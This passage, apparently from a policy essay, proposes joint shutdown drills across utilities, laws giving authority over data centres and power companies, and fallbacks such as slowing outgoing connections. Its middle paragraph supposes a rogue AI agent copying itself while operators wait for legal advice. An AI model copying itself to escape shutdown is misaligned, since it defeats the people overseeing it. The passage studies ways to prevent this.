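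Infrastructure needs its own drill, in which an AI company withdraws a model from a group of utilities at the same time, on an agreed day, with engineers ready to restore it. Testing one utility at a time would miss a shared weakness. If 20 utilities all planned to call in the same retired operators, most would fail a joint drill even if each could pass alone.

Drills can't create legal authority, so legislators would also have to decide who may give orders to data centre operators and power companies. A workable law would specify a trigger other than an electricity shortage, cover generators and batteries, and protect companies that obey in good faith from lawsuits by their other customers. Without that protection, a cautious operator might wait for legal advice, giving the agent time to copy itself.

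If officials still could not shut a system down in time after several years of drills and a new law, the money would be better spent on slowing outgoing connections and maintaining manual backups.
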